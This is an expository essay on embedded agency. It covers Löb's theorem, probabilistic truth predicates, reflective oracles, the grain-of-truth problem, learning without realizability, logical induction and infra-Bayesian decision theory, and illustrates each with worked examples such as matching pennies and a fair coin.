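A stronger reasoner can vouch for a weaker one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains that Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency, but that we can add axioms stating in part that it is sound. The enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either. This limit matters to an agent that wants to rely on the conclusions of a successor or its own improved future self, because a reasoner cannot consistently trust a more powerful one in this way. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem the Löbian obstacle to trust.

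The theorem limits what Emmy can prove about her own reasoning, but she can still have some confidence in it. If she has checked a thousand of her sums and found two mistakes, she has good evidence that her arithmetic is fairly reliable. But that evidence isn't independent, because she checked the sums with the same brain that did them.

Self-knowledge can also mislead an agent that reasons by proof. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 would bring it more, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

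If the agent proved P, it would take the $5. The first half of P, "the agent takes the $10," would then be false, which would make P true, because logic counts an "if" statement with a false first half as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it proves "If P is provable, then P." By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, and if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5. Believing P costs the agent five dollars, and P is true in the logical sense only because the agent acts on it.

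### A probability predicate

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a partial way around Tarski's theorem in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They argued that a language without its own truth predicate can still contain a predicate for the agent's degrees of belief.

Let P(φ) now stand for the probability that the agent gives to a sentence φ. The probabilities have to be coherent, which means that they correspond to some way of spreading probability over all the logically possible worlds. Every contradiction gets probability 0, for example. The agent's language also contains a symbol for these probabilities, so the agent can consider sentences about P('φ'), its own probability for φ. The *reflection principle* connects the symbol with the real probabilities:

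if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1,

for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b. If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.3, it is certain that its probability for rain lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001. The principle does not require it to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.3.

To see what happens to the liar, take a sentence G that says "My probability for G is below 1/2":

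G ⇔ P('G') < 1/2.

Suppose the agent gives G a probability above 1/2. By the reflection principle, it is certain that this probability is above 1/2. It is therefore certain that G is false and must give G probability 0, which contradicts the supposition. If it instead gives G a probability below 1/2, it is certain of that too, so it is certain that G is true and must give G probability 1, which is also a contradiction. P(G) is therefore exactly 1/2.

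A probability of 1/2 for G causes no contradiction, because the agent does not know the exact value. It is certain that its probability for G lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer bounds on either side of 1/2, but it cannot tell from these bounds whether the probability is exactly 1/2 or very slightly less. An outsider who could read the agent's probabilities would see that this one is exactly 1/2, not below it, and conclude that G is false. If the agent could read the number too, it would lower its probability for G to 0, which would make G true.

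*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* gives the same argument for any threshold above 0 and up to 1. For a threshold of 1, let H be the sentence "My probability for H is below 1." If the agent gave H a probability below 1, it would be certain that it did, and so certain of H. It must therefore give H probability 1. But then it is certain that its probability for H is below 1, which is false. The error is infinitesimal, because the agent is also certain that this probability is above 0.999 and above every other fraction less than 1. Still, an agent that satisfies the reflection principle is certain of at least one false statement about itself. A stricter principle would let the agent be certain of such bounds only when they are correct, but because of H, no coherent probabilities satisfy it.

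H also explains why the agent cannot fully endorse its own reflection principle. If it were certain that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle for every sentence, it could follow the argument in the last paragraph and conclude that its probability for H is 1. It would then be certain that H is false, even though it has to give H probability 1. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, an agent that satisfies the reflection principle cannot even give positive probability to a general statement of its own coherence and reflection. Using probability instead of proof therefore avoids Tarski's contradiction but leaves a restriction much like Löb's.

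The proof that suitable probabilities exist resembles the forecast of 600 cars on the bridge, which was correct because it allowed for its own effect. In the proof, an agent hears a complete list of probabilities, then adopts some coherent probabilities that treat the list as accurate to within any margin. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that, for at least one list, the agent could respond by adopting that same list. The theorem gives no method for finding it.

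No program could calculate these probabilities. If one could, we could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, each time accepting the sentence or its negation, whichever had a probability clearly above zero given those already accepted. This would produce a computable, complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which a strengthened version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes probabilities that a program can approach in the limit. The program keeps revising its estimates and they eventually settle, but we can't tell when they are close to their final values.

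Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent should give such a sentence a precise probability. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that an agent should suspend judgment in a "Probabilistic Liar" case, where its degree of belief is itself evidence about whether the belief is true. *How to express self-referential probability* adapts the idea of truth-value gaps, so that some sentences have only a range of probabilities. These proposals fit an agent that knows its own degrees of belief exactly, because exact knowledge makes 1/2 unstable. An agent that has to bet on G needs a number, and the reflection principle gives it one, but that number is based on the structure of G and not on evidence about it.

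### Two agents that predict each other

The same contradiction arises when two agents try to predict each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate this with the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code.

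If each player tries to predict the other by running its program, neither ever reaches a decision, because running the second player's program involves running the first's, which involves running the second's again. No other method could give both players correct predictions either. If the first player will play heads and the second knows it, the second plays tails. But if the first knows that, it plays tails too, and the second's prediction is wrong.

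A *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that tells a program whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, does not let a player predict an opponent that also has one. The player could use the oracle to predict an ordinary program, but the oracle does not cover programs that consult it.

Fallenstein and colleagues therefore define a different kind of oracle, the *reflective oracle*, which does cover them. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

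An oracle that can answer randomly avoids the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answered "yes" more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, which is a contradiction. A bias towards "no" fails for the same reason. The oracle therefore has to answer "yes" exactly half the time, and the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time.

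In matching pennies, each player asks the oracle which choice has the higher expected payoff. Let p be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and q the probability that the second does. The first player wins by matching the second, so heads wins with probability q and tails with probability 1 − q. It is therefore asking whether q is greater than 1/2. The second player wins by choosing differently, so it is asking whether p is less than 1/2.

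- If q were above 1/2, the oracle would send the first player to heads every time, so p would be 1. It would then send the second player to tails every time, so q would be 0.
- If q were below 1/2, the first player would always choose tails, so p would be 0. The second would then always choose heads, so q would be 1.

So q is 1/2. If p were above or below 1/2, q would have to be 0 or 1, so p is also 1/2. Each player is right about how the other chooses, but neither knows how the next penny will land. Wolpert's theorem about two devices still holds, because neither player has a guaranteed answer about the other's choice.

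More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Classical game theory starts from a list of players and treats them as special objects, while here they are programs and an ordinary part of the environment.

Every Nash equilibrium of a game also corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers have to choose the same side of the road, both choose the left under one oracle and the right under another. Their reasoning does not determine which side they choose, and their predictions agree because they consult the same oracle. The theory assumes this agreement and does not explain how two embedded agents would reach it.

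### The grain-of-truth problem

The players of matching pennies above know each other's programs, but real agents usually have to learn how others behave, starting from a prior over the possibilities. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the other players' actual behaviour. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player in an infinitely repeated game has a grain of truth and makes the best choices given its beliefs, play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

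It is hard to give every player a grain of truth at once. The class of strategies that the players have beliefs about must also contain the best strategy given those beliefs, because the other players may be using it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose the class contains only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class, so both players can have a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class.

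Larger classes of strategies usually fail because a learner that considers every strategy in a class tends to need more computing power than any of those strategies. Two such learners cannot each be more powerful than the other, so they usually cannot both consider each other's strategies. For example, AIXI considers only computable environments, so it cannot consider one that contains a second AIXI, whose actions are not computable.

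Leike and colleagues let the class contain every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can produce, and prove two things about it. First, the class contains the weighted mixture of all its environments that a Bayesian learner uses to make predictions. Second, for every environment in the class, a program with the oracle can act optimally. The program queries the oracle to find which of two actions is worth more. If they are worth the same, the answer is random, but either action will do. An optimal learner is therefore also a program with a reflective oracle, so other learners can include it in their priors. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts it, each learner has a grain of truth although its environment may contain "other Bayesian agents of equal power."

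A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies forever without knowing that this is the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The second could also win every round, by playing the opposite of the first agent's pattern. Neither changes, because each began with a high probability that any departure from its routine would end its rewards forever. The agents learn to predict what happens very well, but they stay wrong about what would happen if they acted differently because they are too cautious to try.

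The remedy is to make the agents explore. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent picks an environment at random, favoring those it considers more likely, acts for a while as though that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that agents who do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, with probability approaching 1, in any unknown environment that a program can produce. These agents still generally do not learn what would happen in situations that never arise. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this approach and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

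### Agents that predict themselves

In Leike and colleagues' theory, each learner has beliefs about its environment, which may contain other learners, but not about itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call such agents decoupled in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They argue that an agent needs to model itself as part of the world, because other agents have beliefs about it and act on those beliefs.

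Meulemans and colleagues' *embedded Bayesian agents* have beliefs about whole universes. A universe here is a rule that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, so an agent that predicts which universe it is in also predicts what it will do. In the most general version, which they call MUPI, the agent uses a reflective oracle and considers all computable universes as well as those that contain agents like itself. As in AIXI, simpler universes get more weight.

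An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what others will choose. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A decoupled agent takes the other's choice as fixed and defects, since defecting gets it 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. An embedded agent that gives probability m to the other making the same choice expects 3m from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) from defecting. It cooperates if m is above 5/7, and m will be that high if the agent believes the other is a copy.

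This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists reject it because cooperating does not cause the other copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the connection between similar agents is a real feature of the world and that ignoring it makes predictions worse. They also prove that their simplicity prior always makes an agent's strategy and its environment informative about each other. A universe with two copies of a program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, so the agent expects some similarity from the start. But this expectation comes only from the prior, and the agents it meets may be nothing like the agent itself.

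Meulemans and colleagues show that if such an agent gives positive probability to the true universe, including its own part in it, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the future does not resemble the past. MUPI agents meet this condition, so they can hold consistent beliefs about each other's beliefs about them, and so on without end. Meulemans and colleagues also show that, under the same condition, agents that interact approach what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs.

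Meulemans and colleagues show convergence to a subjective equilibrium, but their result does not extend to the separate *embedded equilibrium*, in which the strategies are best given the agents' true similarities. For example, an agent might always cooperate because it falsely believes that the other agent would defect if the first one did. If it never defects, all its predictions about what actually happens can be correct even though that belief is false. Demski and Garrabrant describe an extreme case, in which an agent is certain that it will not take an action. Calculating the expected result of that action then requires dividing zero by zero.

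### Correct odds and unlimited computation

Reflective oracles give embedded agents much of what Alexei has. An agent can consider and learn to predict worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, and even worlds that contain the agent itself. It can therefore be part of the world and still have consistent beliefs about the whole of it. But the agent learns only the true probabilities. In matching pennies these are even odds in every round, so a player who has learned them perfectly still mispredicts its opponent's next move half the time.

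A reflective oracle requires unlimited computation, again because of the liar paradox. If a program could calculate the odds of the oracle's answers to any question, it could calculate how likely the oracle is to answer "yes" when asked whether the program will output 1. It could then output 0 if "yes" was the more likely answer and 1 otherwise. Because the program's output would be fixed, the oracle would have to give one answer with certainty, and that answer would always be wrong. Randomizing therefore avoids the paradox only if no program can calculate the odds in advance.

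Leike and colleagues show that a program can approach a reflective oracle in the limit. It builds a table of approximate answers, first to one question, then to two, and so on, and revises earlier entries whenever it cannot extend the table consistently. Each entry changes direction only finitely often before it settles. An agent could stop this search at any point and use the answers it had, but it would not know whether the next step would reverse them.

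## Learning when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses

Agents that share a reflective oracle learn to predict one another because each starts by giving the true world positive probability. This assumption is called *realizability*, or a grain of truth in games. It is written π(μ) > 0, where π is the agent's prior and μ is the true environment. Most proofs that a Bayesian learner ends up with accurate beliefs depend on it, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the probabilities an agent already has, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls an environment non-realizable when the agent does not or cannot consider it possible at the start of learning.

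An embedded agent without an oracle usually can't justify assuming that the true world is among its hypotheses. Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy explain why in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). To test a hypothesis, a learner has to calculate what the hypothesis predicts, so the hypothesis must be easier to compute than the learner. But the world contains the learner, and perhaps other agents more complex than the learner, so no hypothesis the learner can run will describe the world perfectly.

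The argument does not rule out an agent that has written down a short, correct description of its world but cannot run it, which is a different problem that I discuss below. Dualistic agents can also have incomplete lists of hypotheses, but Alexei is large enough to add any game to his list, while Emmy cannot in general add her world to hers.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches someone toss a fair coin. It has only two hypotheses: the coin lands heads with probability 3/4, or it lands heads with probability 1/4. The agent starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by

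(3/4) ÷ (1/4) = 3,

and each tail multiplies them by 1/3. After any number of tosses, the odds are therefore 3 raised to the power of heads minus tails.

Since the coin is fair, each toss is equally likely to raise or lower the logarithm of the odds by the same amount. This is a symmetric random walk, which with probability 1 visits every level infinitely often. At some point heads will lead by ten, and the agent will favour 3/4 by 59,049 to 1. Later tails will lead by ten, and it will favour 1/4 by the same odds, and these reversals will continue forever.

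More evidence makes the agent more confident, because the typical gap between the number of heads and the number of tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 96 per cent chance that the agent is more than 99.8 per cent certain of one of its two false hypotheses.

Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong without realizability, and the coin illustrates most of them. The agent's probabilities oscillate and are badly calibrated. When it gives heads a probability of about 3/4, heads comes up only half the time. Its estimate of the coin's average swings between two wrong values. In richer problems, the agent may also be wrong about hidden variables and what causes what.

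The oscillation is endless only if the truth lies exactly midway between the hypotheses. If the coin landed heads 55 per cent of the time, the walk would drift upwards, and the agent would eventually become and remain certain that the probability of heads is 3/4, which is false.

The agent sees every toss correctly, and the tosses easily separate a fair coin from the two biased ones. If 50 of the first 100 tosses were heads, a third hypothesis, that the chance of heads is 1/2, would be ahead of each of the others by about 1.8 million to one. The agent fails to identify the truth because none of its hypotheses says the coin is fair, not because the evidence underdetermines the answer.

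### What a mixture still guarantees

A Bayesian agent has one guarantee that does not depend on realizability, and it concerns the loss on the agent's forecasts. A forecaster that gave probability p to what then happened loses log₂(1/p) bits, so it loses nothing if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and two bits if p was 1/4. Losses add up over a sequence of events.

The agent's forecast is a mixture of its hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. If h(e) is the probability that hypothesis h gives to a whole sequence of evidence e, the mixture gives that sequence the probability

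M(e) = sum over all h of π(h) × h(e).

Every term in the sum is at least zero, so the total is at least as large as any one term:

M(e) ≥ π(h) × h(e).

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + log₂(1/π(h)).

If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1024, the mixture's total loss can never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 10 bits, however long the sequence of events. The proof doesn't depend on where the evidence came from, so the limit holds even if every hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts and the agent's probabilities to its trust in them. The agent shifts its trust to whichever expert has been doing better, fast enough to keep its losses close to the best expert's.

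The guarantee is that the agent will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis on its list, not that it will find the truth. In the coin example each hypothesis has a weight of 1/2, so the agent never falls more than one bit behind the better of the two. But both predict poorly. A forecaster that always said 1/2 would lose exactly one bit per toss, while one that always said 3/4 would lose about 1.21 on average. After 10,000 tosses the agent is typically about 2,000 bits behind the forecaster that always said 1/2, even though it is still within one bit of its best hypothesis.

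The difference matters if the agent bets. Suppose it can pay 60 cents for either a ticket that returns $1 on heads or one that returns $1 on tails. When it is nearly certain that the chance of heads is 3/4, it values the heads ticket at about 75 cents and buys it. When it is nearly certain that the chance is 1/4, it buys the tails ticket. Each ticket is really worth 50 cents, so the agent loses an average of 10 cents on almost every toss.

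### AIXI's predictions and AIXI's actions

One way to make the guarantee more useful is to use a very long list of hypotheses. AIXI uses the *Solomonoff prior*, in which each hypothesis is a program for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. A hypothesis's weight is the chance of producing its program by tossing a coin for each bit. This chance is 2^−ℓ for a program of ℓ bits, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024. A program can also use further tosses as a source of randomness, so the list includes worlds governed partly by chance.

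By the bound above, AIXI's forecasts are at most about ℓ bits worse than those of any computable predictor whose program is ℓ bits long. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that we should not say AIXI assumes the world is computable, because even in an uncomputable world it predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor. Matching the best computable predictor is a very demanding standard, though that predictor may still fall short of the truth.

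It is not known whether AIXI acts well when its true environment is not among its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant mention two proofs that AIXI or a close variant acts well, and both assume realizability. The first shows that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from its own prior, which is nearly true by definition. The second shows that a version of AIXI that explores by Thompson sampling does as well as possible in the long run in any environment that a program with access to coin tosses could produce.

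The bound on prediction doesn't carry over because it only compares forecasts of the sequence of observations that occurred. Like the matching-pennies players who never left their routines, an agent can forecast that sequence very well and still be wrong about actions it never takes, since those errors don't add to its prediction loss. An agent that followed a different hypothesis might have taken one of those actions and seen a different sequence, which the bound doesn't cover. If the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, enough exploration will eventually make it the top-ranked one, but otherwise exploration may only move the agent from one false hypothesis to another.

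Demski and Garrabrant worry less about uncomputable worlds than about how AIXI meets its standard. It does so by being much larger than anything it has to learn about, which an embedded agent cannot be.

### When the agent's own actions are part of what it predicts

AIXI's hypotheses cover only the environment. Since an embedded agent's actions are also events in the world, the most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, *joint AIXI*, which applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations.

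This change removes realizability. A program can approximate the probabilities in each of joint AIXI's hypotheses from below, but Meulemans and colleagues note that a program probably cannot do this for joint AIXI itself. If so, the agent's own behaviour is not among its hypotheses, and the history that it and its environment produce together may not be either. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about the actions, so they let an adversary choose them and ask whether the agent can still learn to predict its observations.

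They use about the simplest possible environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same digit as a reward. Adapting a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never converges on this rule. Infinitely often, its probability for the correct digit is below 1 by more than some fixed amount, and its probability for the whole run of correct digits shrinks to zero. The ordinary AIXI mixture avoids this failure because its hypotheses include the copying environment. By the mixture bound, its probability for the correct run therefore never falls below a fixed positive number.

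The failure arises because the Solomonoff prior includes programs that stop producing output. The probabilities that the next digit is 0 and that it is 1 can therefore add up to less than 1, and the remainder is in effect the probability that the history ends there. Wyeth and Hutter prove that rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem. In any deterministic environment on AIXI's list that keeps producing observations, the rescaled mixture's probability for the correct next observation approaches 1, whatever the actions. Together, the two theorems imply that the original version keeps expecting the history to end, rather than continuing to expect the wrong digit.

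In these theorems, an agent succeeds if it correctly predicts its observations given its actions, even if it does not predict the actions correctly. Even by this standard, Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling will work in environments that involve chance. They also do not know how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions, because no program could produce the adversary's sequence, and joint AIXI might never produce it either. The negative result is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of embedded agent than it looks.

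Meulemans and colleagues point out that Wyeth and Hutter offered joint AIXI to illustrate what can go wrong, not as a solution. Wyeth and Hutter favour an AIXI with a reflective oracle, which makes the learning problem realizable again, but they regard its need for unlimited computation as a serious limitation, particularly for understanding how an agent might improve itself.

### Having the right description and not knowing what follows from it

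Suppose Emmy is lucky enough to have the correct hypothesis. She lives in the Game of Life, has written down its rule and starting grid, and then sees that a certain cell is black. To apply Bayes' rule, she must multiply the odds of her hypothesis by the probability it gave to that observation. But working out whether the rule makes the cell black might take her a thousand years, so she can't tell whether the observation supports her hypothesis or refutes it.

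Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something we could work out from what we already know, but haven't. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain it with a computer whose program we know. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we can't work out what the computer will print. If it prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, we could calculate the answer without observing anything, and until we do, our uncertainty is logical.

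Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. Someone who obeyed the law would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

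Demski and Garrabrant argue that Bayesian updating fails for mathematical statements for the same reason it fails for the agent with the coin. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can assign probabilities that respect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. Every prior that a program can compute therefore lacks a correct hypothesis, and as the probabilities are updated on each newly proved theorem, they can swing wildly instead of approaching sensible values.

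### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different standard for judging beliefs about mathematics. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so an agent that gives a conjecture a probability of 0.7 has to buy and sell shares in it at 70 cents.

Three things determine how the market works:

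- A *deductive process* slowly publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- The *market* is the list of prices that the agent posts each day.
- A *trader* is a strategy that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It may spend more time thinking each day, but only up to some fixed power of n, such as n².

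A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem is published on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. From then on, each new share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents.

Traders can also make money on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither φ nor ψ has a proof, but "φ or ψ" does. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility. If the prices don't change, the trader can keep doing this.

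The *logical induction criterion* is that no trader of this kind exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program produces prices that meet this criterion. Roughly, the program pools more and more traders and searches for prices at which the pool makes almost nothing. Traders must respond gradually to price changes, which guarantees that such prices exist. Otherwise a trader could buy the liar-like sentence "My price is below 50 cents" whenever it was true and sell it whenever it was false, leaving the agent with no stable price. If that trader had to shift gradually from buying to selling, there would be some price at which it did neither.

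An agent that meets the criterion cannot oscillate forever as the agent with the coin does. If its price for some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents on each swing. So every price converges. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final prices are consistent with each other, with theorems at $1 and refuted sentences at $0.

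More surprisingly, a logical inductor learns to assign reasonable probabilities to statements before they are proved. Suppose the theorems on a list are quick to write down but increasingly hard to prove, so that the first takes a day, the next ten days, and the next a hundred. A logical inductor learns to price each one near $1 by about the time it comes up on the list, long before it is proved. Otherwise, a trader that exploited the pattern could profit from the low prices. Similarly, if the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the inductor learns to give each a probability of about 1/10 of being a 7.

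These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on how long this takes are poor. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still satisfy the criterion, since no trader can make unlimited profits in a million days. So an agent can't use the criterion to judge how far to trust today's price. The program also uses its resources inefficiently, and it has no method for deciding what to think about or what to do.

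Logical induction judges an agent's beliefs by whether any efficient strategy could make unlimited money betting against them, rather than by whether they are true. It still relies on truth in one place, because its deductive process must publish only genuine theorems. An embedded agent would have to run that process on its own hardware or read the results through its own sensors, so it would have no independent way to check what the process publishes.

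A reader commenting on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* raised a deeper objection to theories like Solomonoff's and Garrabrant's. Each describes an ideal that searches a class of practical strategies and follows the best, but the search itself is not a practical strategy. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is uncomputable although its hypotheses are computable, and Garrabrant's logical inductor runs slower than the traders it has to withstand. Any agent we can build is one of the strategies being searched. The reader compared calling such an agent an approximation of the ideal to saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult every possible player and weight their moves by past success." She isn't following that rule even approximately, though she may make similar moves.

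Another reader replied that perfect chess play also requires an impossible search, through every continuation of the game, yet programs play well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating who is winning. The first reader answered that a single ideal can have many cut-down versions, some good and some useless, and that knowing the ideal isn't enough to tell which are which. I think the first reader is right that closeness to an ideal in the limit is not by itself a reason to favor any particular program. But the theorems are still informative for embedded agents. Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can avoid endless oscillation without containing a correct hypothesis, which nobody could have inferred from the failure of the Bayesian approach.

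### Hypotheses about part of the world

The agent with the coin has to choose between two complete hypotheses about it, both false. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Appel and Kosoy introduced, allows incomplete hypotheses. Their example is "every other bit is a 0". An agent could learn and use this regularity even if it couldn't predict the remaining bits.

Mathematically, such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit it. The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The agent does not assign probabilities to the members, which economists call *Knightian uncertainty* after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainties without them. The agent evaluates each course of action by the lowest expected value that any member of the set gives it, and chooses the one whose lowest value is highest. Appel and Kosoy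 imagine an opponent, called Murphy, who picks the worst case for the agent.

Suppose the agent watching the coin has the single hypothesis that, at each toss, the probability of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4. This is true of a fair coin, though it also allows biased ones. In the worst case, a heads ticket and a tails ticket are each worth 25 cents. When tickets cost 60 cents, the Bayesian agent loses 10 cents a toss, while this agent buys neither ticket and loses nothing. But if it were offered only a heads ticket, for 30 cents, it would refuse that too and miss an average gain of 20 cents.

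Infra-Bayesianism therefore counts the agent as successful if it gets at least the worst-case reward under its hypothesis, even if it never learns the whole truth. This guarantee still requires the hypothesis to be true, though it can be incomplete. If the coin landed heads one time in ten, the agent could pay 20 cents for a heads ticket worth 10 cents. A wider set makes this mistake less likely but lowers the guaranteed minimum, and if the agent rules out nothing, Murphy can make every action look equally bad. The approach weakens the realizability assumption without removing it, because the agent still needs a true statement about its world that is informative enough to act on.

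### Keeping track of what did not happen

Learning is harder to define for sets of distributions than for single ones. Appel and Kosoy illustrate the difficulty with another fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 if it says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says when the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

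Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent should plan on that. The only choice left is what to say when the coin lands heads. The expected rewards are:

| Plan if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about the other possibility. Saying "heads" would get it 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would get it 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

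Appel and Kosoy solve this by having the agent remember the expected reward it would have received if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent averages these amounts with the rewards it can still get, which restores the figures in the table, and so it says "tails", as it had planned.

As a result, an infra-Bayesian agent's state of mind includes both an opinion about the world and a record of rewards in histories that the agent knows did not occur. Two such agents with the same evidence but different goals would have to keep different records, whereas a Bayesian agent's beliefs do not depend on its goals.

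The same worst-case reasoning can cover worlds that respond to an agent's whole way of choosing, which no ordinary hypothesis about a fixed environment can describe. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1. A predictor has put $10 in the closed box if and only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. For a perfect predictor, Appel and Kosoy would list two environments, one for each prediction, and add an imaginary rule that contradicting the prediction brings an enormous reward. An environment whose prediction the agent would contradict is then never the worst case. In the worst case, the agent gets $10 if it takes only the closed box and $1 if it takes both, so it takes only the closed box.

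### A first test of caution

For several years infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely theoretical. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they describe as the first learning agent to implement it. In one experiment the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. Before each pull, an unknown process sets the chance of winning, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected win rate of at least 0.4. Even if the first arm kept paying more, the agent would not switch, because an adversary might be luring it.

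The Bayesian agents in this experiment do worse only because Aryal and colleagues made each of them certain of one extreme combination of chances. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all the permitted combinations equally likely would also pull the second arm. They claim that the infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage of being able to act on the ranges alone, without anyone choosing a prior.

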